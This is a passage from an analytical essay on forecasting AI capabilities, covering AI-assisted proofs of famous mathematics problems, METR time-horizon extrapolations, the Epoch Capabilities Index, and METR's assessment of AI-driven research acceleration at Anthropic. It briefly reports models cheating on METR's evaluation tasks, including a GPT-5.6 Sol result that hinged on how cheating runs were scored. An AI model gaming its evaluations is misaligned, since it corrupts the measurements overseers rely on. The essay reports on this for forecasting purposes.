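The result is strong evidence that the model can do hard mathematics, but it is less clear how independently it did so. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts a complaint by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems and had put their drafts into an OpenAI coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and says he got no answer. OpenAI denies having used their data or ideas, which outsiders cannot check. Even a rumour is useful, because it helps a company decide which problems may be worth assigning to 10,000 agents.

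On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group settles one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI has not published the failures, so outsiders can't see which kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

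Checking is still far from complete. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. A correct result may also be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

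Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specific or went against what experts believed. If it did, it was choosing problems as well as solving them, which none of the other mathematical tests examines. OpenAI did not reply when *Scientific American* asked about this.

Then, on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average distribution. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it. They confirmed four things:

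- The Lean version of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors.
- The code proves exactly that statement, and not a slightly different one.
- Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

The proof is therefore about as certain to be correct as one can be when no person has read it in full. The Navier–Stokes paper that Alpöge and Buckmaster posted that day, which claims a singularity with no external force, is less certain. In late November, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that their proof depends on.

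The Riemann proof does not meet the 2030 target, which allows no human help. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some that Alpöge cannot yet explain. The proof is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but nobody has measured how much the model could have done alone.

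It is also too early to say which of Boden's kinds of creativity the proof involved. In March the mathematician Terence Tao said that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, which quotes him, describes the proof as too long and too rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary once someone finds a simpler route.

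### Research without an answer key

In most research no program can check the result, so testers have to rely on expert judges. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had 49 researchers in language processing write project proposals and used a language model to produce others on the same topics. 79 expert reviewers then rated the proposals without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the researchers' 4.84. Reviewers thought the model's ideas slightly less feasible.

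An idea that looks new and exciting can seem less so once someone tries it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers randomly assigned ideas from the model and from human experts to 43 experts, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers then scored the papers. Scores for the model's ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's earlier advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

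This pair of studies is the best evidence that AI systems score too well when their ideas are judged only on paper. Testers should have ideas carried out before scoring them, although that is slow and expensive. But the ideas came from a 2024 model, so the studies provide little evidence about how good current models' ideas are.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the reverse division of labour in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). People supplied research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer them and did all of the engineering. The researchers who wrote the original papers then assessed the agents' results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

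Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have learned the answers in training. They failed at the open-ended part of the work, not the programming, as one would expect if training on automatically checked tasks carries over only partly to open-ended work. However, two cases are too few to give a success rate, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may judge other answers harshly. A fairer test would also give the questions to outside researchers, with the same amount of time, and ask the authors to judge all the answers without knowing who produced them.

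### Variety

A system can give good answers one at a time and still be a poor source of ideas if the answers are all alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues used 26,000 real requests that have many possible good answers, and found that a single model often repeats itself and that models from different companies give very similar answers. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as either a river or a weaver.

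Si and his colleagues had the same problem. Their model generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Running ten times as many agents therefore produces far fewer than ten times as many distinct ideas.

Similar answers from AI models do no harm when a problem has one right answer, and the 10,000 agents that worked on Navier–Stokes all ran on one model. Similarity matters more when nobody knows which approach will work, because fields usually progress when people try different ones. If most laboratories relied on a few similar models, they might all neglect the same promising approach. But people's answers can be similar too, and many people would also compare time to a river. Testers should put each question to a comparable number of people and count the distinct good answers from each group, because the similarity of the models'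 answers means little without that comparison.

### Recombination, search and the human standard

Sceptics can accept all of the mathematical results and still deny that they show creativity. They argue that a model recombines what it has read, or that it tries so many possibilities that a checking program eventually accepts one. The recombination objection is much weaker than the second.

Models rely heavily on known techniques. Epoch AI's paper on *FrontierMath Erdős* places AI solutions on a spectrum. Towards one end, solutions recombine known results in ways "that can amount to legitimate research-level mathematics", though the paper adds that it can be hard to judge where a given solution falls. But most human research would fail a test that excluded recombination. Mathematicians constantly prove new theorems by applying a technique from one area in another, and journals publish the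 results as original work. Boden counts combining as creative, and Tao's remark about the Riemann hypothesis allows for a proof that only connects two areas. Very few professionals ever transform their field, so the 2030 target, which compares AI with the 90th percentile of professionals, cannot fairly require AI to do so.

A sceptic also can't insist that the solver must fully understand the work and get it right first time, because mathematics normally proceeds by people making mistakes and other people finding them. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released a long proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. Readers have since used AI to find possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem*.

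The objection about search is stronger. Suppose a model makes 5,000 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it.

- With a perfect checker, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the checker finds it.
- If the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, it will pass about 5 good answers and 50 bad ones. An answer picked from these at random has about a 9% chance of being right.
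- With no checker, an answer picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being right.

The same model would look brilliant in a field with reliable checking and useless in one without it. Real systems search on a large scale. Scientific American reports that when Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 subordinate agents to vet them. It ended with a lesser result on how many of the relevant points obey the hypothesis. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to get from there to a full proof.

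People search too, and a mathematician may abandon dozens of approaches before one works. Good researchers stand out because they discard most bad ideas early, without a formal check, which saves them years. The mathematical evidence suggests that models have some of this ability. There are far too many possible proofs for blind trial to succeed in 72 hours, yet GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 on all six attempts, once for only $47. But we don't know how well models can judge which ideas are promising in subjects where they haven't trained against automatic checks.

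Testing a proposed medical treatment requires a trial, and testing a proposed material requires making and measuring it. In law and business strategy, people may never agree on whether an answer is right. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

The studies with human judges are consistent with that, since AI did worse in them than in mathematics, but they don't confirm it because they used older models. Si and colleagues used a model from 2024, and Kirgis and colleagues ran their agents before GPT-6 Astra came out. To find out how much automatic checking matters, a tester would have to give one model, at one date, unsolved problems in fields with and without such checks, and compare it with professionals in each field. If the model did nearly as well against professionals in the fields without checks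 as in the fields with them, the search objection would be much weaker.

### A model that knows nothing after 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of the most demanding kind of creativity. Developers would train a model only on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915.

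By 1911 most of the ideas behind general relativity existed. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had noticed that a person in free fall does not feel gravity. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into one four-dimensional geometry, and Bernhard Riemann had worked out the mathematics of curved spaces in the 1850s. Einstein still had to treat gravity as the curvature of space and time, and find the equations that relate the curvature to matter. This was a transformation in Boden's sense, because earlier physicists had treated space and time as a fixed background.

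The test also has a good way to check a model's answer. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model that wrote down the right equations could derive that figure from them.

This test would be hard to run well. Later knowledge could leak in through modern introductions to old books, or through the examples that developers use in reinforcement learning. Mentioning gravity and curved space together in a question would give away the main idea. There is also much less text from before 1911 than current models train on, so a model might fail only because it was weak in general.

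Rediscovering general relativity is also far too hard to serve as a test of human-level ability. Einstein needed eight years from his first insight, and almost every other physicist of the time would have failed. Success would be remarkable evidence of transformational creativity, but forecasters would learn very little from failure about whether AI matches strong professionals. Testers would learn more from a range of training cut-off dates and a longer list of discoveries, most of them modest and made independently by several people. They could then compare the model's success rate with how many specialists worked on each problem at the time and how many solved it.

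## Extrapolating measured trends

Percentage scores are a poor basis for long forecasts because they stop at 100%. For example, the steep rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 doesn't show when AI will match strong professionals. A forecaster needs a measure that can keep rising for years, an estimate of how fast it rises, and the level that the target requires.

Forecasters most often use the time horizon, a measure that METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing successfully.

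### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. Time Horizon 1.1, the set it introduced in January 2026, has 228 of them.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
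3. The model attempts each task six times with tools, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each task length, and reads off the length at which the chance is 50%.
5. METR does the same for other models, then fits a trend to their horizons and release dates. It usually reports the trend as a doubling time.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A tester can't make a long task by combining short ones. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

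The curve in step 4 is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. If t is the length of a task, H is the 50% horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ H)^k)

When t equals H, the chance is 1 ÷ 2, or 50%.

Two models are enough to roughly reproduce step 5. On Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) has a horizon of 214 minutes. That is a 61-fold rise, or 5.9 doublings, in 29 months, which gives a doubling time of 4.9 months. METR's fit to all its leading models since 2023 gives 4.3 months.

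### Why the 80% horizon is much shorter

The formula also gives the horizon for other success rates. For an 80% chance, (t ÷ H)^k has to equal one quarter, so:

80% horizon = H ÷ 4^(1/k)

If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. The difference was larger for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR's original estimates for that model were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5, so k is about 0.8. On the same curve, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

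In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus criticises the 50% bar and the use of human time as a measure of difficulty. He is right that a model that succeeds only half the time is not reliable. Running it several times and checking its answers only partly makes up for this. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third, so repeated attempts would help only with the remaining tasks, where its results varied.

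A forecaster can address Marcus's objection to the 50% threshold by requiring a higher success rate, which makes the forecast date later. The assumed rate of progress can stay the same, because METR finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% time horizons.

### From a horizon to a date

Suppose the target is a 50% chance of completing a work-month of 167 hours, which is a 2,000-hour working year divided by 12. The starting point is METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that it evaluated in March 2026. The number of doublings needed is:

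log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4

The forecaster then multiplies the number of doublings needed by a doubling time. In its release of Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Several later estimates are close to four months. The work-month is therefore about 10 months away if the doubling time is 89 days, 13.5 months if it is four months and 22 months if it is 196 days.

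The table below repeats the calculation for harder targets. A work-year is 12 times as long as a work-month, so reaching it takes 3.6 more doublings. Requiring 80% success adds two more doublings, because Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about four hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Target | Doublings from March 2026 | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
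|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month, 50% success | 3.4 | January 2027 | April 2027 | January 2028 |
| Work-month, 80% success | 5.4 | July 2027 | December 2027 | February 2029 |
| Work-year, 50% success | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| Work-year, 80% success | 9.0 | May 2028 | March 2029 | January 2031 |

Changing the target from the top row to the bottom row moves the date by 16 months at the fastest rate and by three years at the slowest. The choice of doubling time matters about as much, so two people can read the same chart correctly and reach dates four years apart.

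### How uncertain the starting point and the rate are

METR can measure a model well only if some tasks are too hard for it. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of those. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could therefore be a statistical artifact. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks, so the starting point in the table is uncertain too.

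The doubling time depends on which tasks METR uses. When it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new task set lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Cheating adds more uncertainty. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

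The human times may also be wrong. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. Leaving out the people who failed could also make hard tasks look shorter than they are. If every human time were too long by a factor of two, every horizon would be too long by the same factor, and a forecast date would shift by one doubling time. If the error were larger for long tasks, whose times METR has mostly estimated without timing anyone, the doubling time itself would be wrong. That would be more serious, because the resulting forecast error grows with every doubling.

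So far, forecasts based on the long-run rate have underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra noted that the long-run rate implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Allowing for a possible acceleration, she gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. Within weeks METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

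METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work-week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and because the update adds new tasks, they can only be roughly compared with the old horizons.

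They still allow a check on the worked example. If a work-week means that the 50% horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, a work-month was then 2.1 doublings away. At 3.6 months each, those doublings would take about seven and a half months and end in April 2027, the same date as in the table's four-month column. At the 196-day rate, the horizon would have been only about 30 hours by September. The update therefore fits the faster rates better, and it puts the horizon near the top of the range Cotra expected for the end of the year.

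### Clean tasks and real work

METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work. They come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and the model doesn't have to deal with other people. Few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic scores.

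AI companies have begun to publish results from real work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October figures suggest a 50% horizon of somewhat under three hours, less than a tenth of the work-week horizon from METR's new tasks. Naam finds an even larger difference at 80% success. He estimates that AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolating METR's chart gives task lengths 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's.

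Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who already knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time, so a ten-hour task on METR's scale could take a researcher at OpenAI one hour. The rest of the difference probably comes from aspects of real work that are hard for agents, such as vague goals and missing context.

A constant gap delays the date without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap adds five doublings, or 20 months at four months each, and Naam accepts that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If the gap keeps growing, the error in dates based on METR's trend will increase each year.

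OpenAI's results for longer tasks look better. Its agents did better on 4–8 hour tasks in October than on 2–4 hour tasks in March, so the length of task they complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones for reasons unrelated to length. But OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so both growth rates are uncertain.

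### Whether the trend will bend

The dates in the table assume a constant doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that an exponential fitted the data for models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line did. The exponential also fitted better than a hyperbola, a curve that accelerates until it reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowing. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so we can't tell from the data so far where the levelling would begin.

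Small changes add up over seven doublings, the distance from 16 hours to a work-year at 50% success:

- If every doubling takes four months, the date is July 2028.
- If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it is December 2027.
- If each later one takes 10% more time, it is May 2029.

One argument for an upward bend is that someone who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may need less new skill than earlier ones. AI may also speed up AI research, but that needs separate evidence. *AI 2027* used an accelerating curve in which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, a commenter on tdo's post thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against the curve. Mythos Preview reached about four hours early in 2026, only months later than the curve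 predicted.

Those who expect the trend to bend downward argue that the recent speed comes from a change developers can make only once. A LessWrong post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, attributes the speed to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase this training very quickly while it used little of their computing budget, but growth should slow in 2026 or 2027, once it uses a sizeable share. The post estimates current growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. METR's November update gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowing yet. Limits on chips and electricity could still slow growth later.

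### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI estimates a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the model's results on many benchmarks. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best reproduce the benchmark results. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones can still separate the best models. The index also depends less on one organisation's tasks than METR's horizon does.

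The highest score was 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's own version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

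The calculation is simpler than for horizons because the index rises by a roughly steady number of points. Suppose a forecaster thinks reaching the target requires a score 20 points above GPT-6 Astra's, slightly more than the rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. A model would reach that score in November 2027 at 16.4 points a year, in February 2028 at 14 points a year, and in March 2029 at the earlier rate of eight points a year.

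According to Naam, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models that METR has measured. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and at eight points a year, it doubles every 7.5 months. The two measures therefore show much the same acceleration, but they are not independent, because the conversion comes from METR's own measurements and both measures rely mainly on tasks with a clear test of success.

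### What length would count as human-level

Nobody knows which horizon or ECI score would amount to human-level problem solving. A work-month is a convenient but arbitrary threshold. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that METR's study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. Horizons have doubled faster since then, which has weakened the evidence against those forecasts, but the main argument still holds.

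Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares several, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizon lengths, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The 2030 target requires success in eight of ten fields, so the date depends on the AI system's eighth-best field. If the horizon in that field were 100 times shorter than in software, reaching the same horizon would take 6.6 more doublings, or about 27 months at four months each.

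Such differences affect the date, but a more basic problem is that a longer horizon on well-specified tasks may not show that a system is better at open-ended ones. METR tested this directly in its November update by asking models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but they are closer to the 2030 target than most of the tasks behind the trend, and the models that did poorly on them can finish a week of programming.

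A forecaster can still work out how large the gap between METR's tasks and the open-ended work in the target could be without making the 2030 claim false. Suppose the standard is a work-year at 80% success. If time horizons double every four months, models meet it on METR's kind of task in March 2029, almost 22 months before the deadline. That leaves time for 5.4 more doublings, enough to close a constant gap of about 42 times. Naam's estimates of 33 and 41 times are close to that limit, and they come from AI research, where models are probably stronger than in most fields. If the doubling time is 89 days, the claim could hold even with a gap of more than 1,000 times, but if it is 196 days, the claim fails even with no gap. All three results assume that AI improves at open-ended work as fast as it does at software tasks, and METR's new judgement tasks have not been running long enough to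 show whether it does.

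## Estimating how far AI speeds up its own development

Most of the forecasts with the earliest dates rely on AI speeding up its own development, which a trend with a constant doubling time leaves out. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems arrive sooner and do more of the research, so the next ones arrive sooner still. *AI 2027* is built on this feedback, and in Astral Codex Ten's summary, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to boost AI research substantially, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Some economic models give similar results, with many years of progress at the current rate compressed into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

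The size of the effect depends on how much of the research AI can speed up and how much progress the extra research produces.

### The share of the work that goes faster

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much a partial improvement speeds up a whole process. If a share p of the work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

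If AI makes 80% of research work 12 times faster, then in a project that used to take 100 days, 80 days of work take 6.7 days and the other 20 are unchanged. The project now takes 26.7 days, which is 3.75 times faster. If AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still take 20 days, which is five times faster than before. Raising AI's share to 95%, still at 12 times the speed, would make the project 7.7 times faster. Once AI is fast, further gains come mainly from extending it to the work that people still do at the old speed.

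Nobody outside the AI companies knows this share. Anthropic estimates that the part of its AI research that Claude "leads", doing the work end to end under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, and the figure leaves out work that people lead with Claude's help, which accounts for most of the speed-up so far. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Google has published less, though *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes its co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI systems developing their own successors.

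Another clue is that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher effectively gets done. His reasoning uses the same limit as Amdahl's law. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before. Even instant coding could then only double code output, because the other work would fill the whole day. The eightfold rise suggests that other work limits output less strictly than this.

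That conclusion depends on the new code being as concise and useful as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with it. One reader replied to Kwa that AI lets people test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before.

### The return on research effort

Faster research does not necessarily produce ever-faster progress, because discoveries may get harder to make. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles.

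Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1, the next doubling needs twice as much research, and twice as many researchers are available to do it, so it takes the same time as the last one. If r is above 1, the next doubling needs less than twice as much research, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

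| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for five doublings, if the first takes four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 40 months |
| 1 | The same | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 16 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 11 months |

Eth and Davidson think r is probably above 1, but their evidence comes from past efficiency gains made by human researchers. The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant, since software cannot become more efficient forever. The calculation applies only once AI does essentially all of the research. Until then, the work people still do limits the feedback, as in Amdahl's law.

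### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence that the feedback has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and measures of algorithmic efficiency. They also held about 15 interviews. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

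METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Growth rose from about 15 points a year to about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. The estimate includes three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. A technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR attributes its higher figure to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

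The confidence interval understates the uncertainty, because METR had to make several choices before fitting the trend. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

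Toby Ord also gets 1.4 times, using a different method. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. If that jump explains part of the rise, the underlying trend is less steep. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* relays a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

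Both replies require outsiders to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but readers who can't check most of this evidence should use METR's broad range of 1.3 to 3 rather than the narrower interval around 1.9.

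### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips, hiring more people or having a good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but describes this figure as very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

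If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If Ord's estimate of 1.4 is right and AI's share is the same, AI alone makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

Most of the published support for the 80% guess is circumstantial. The change came at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. Researchers told METR that Claude had helped them find promising directions, because they could give it ten ideas at once and see which worked. Anthropic's staff said AI mainly assists people rather than doing research alone, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

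METR didn't find any bottleneck in compute, data or algorithmic ideas that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks as well.

The estimate has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold close to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model crosses the threshold when Anthropic sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration factor was below 2. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures.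 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's statement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, thinks that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic first wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, the company wrote in a later version that it has crossed it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks of METR's report, including where the company stands in relation to this policy.

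### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

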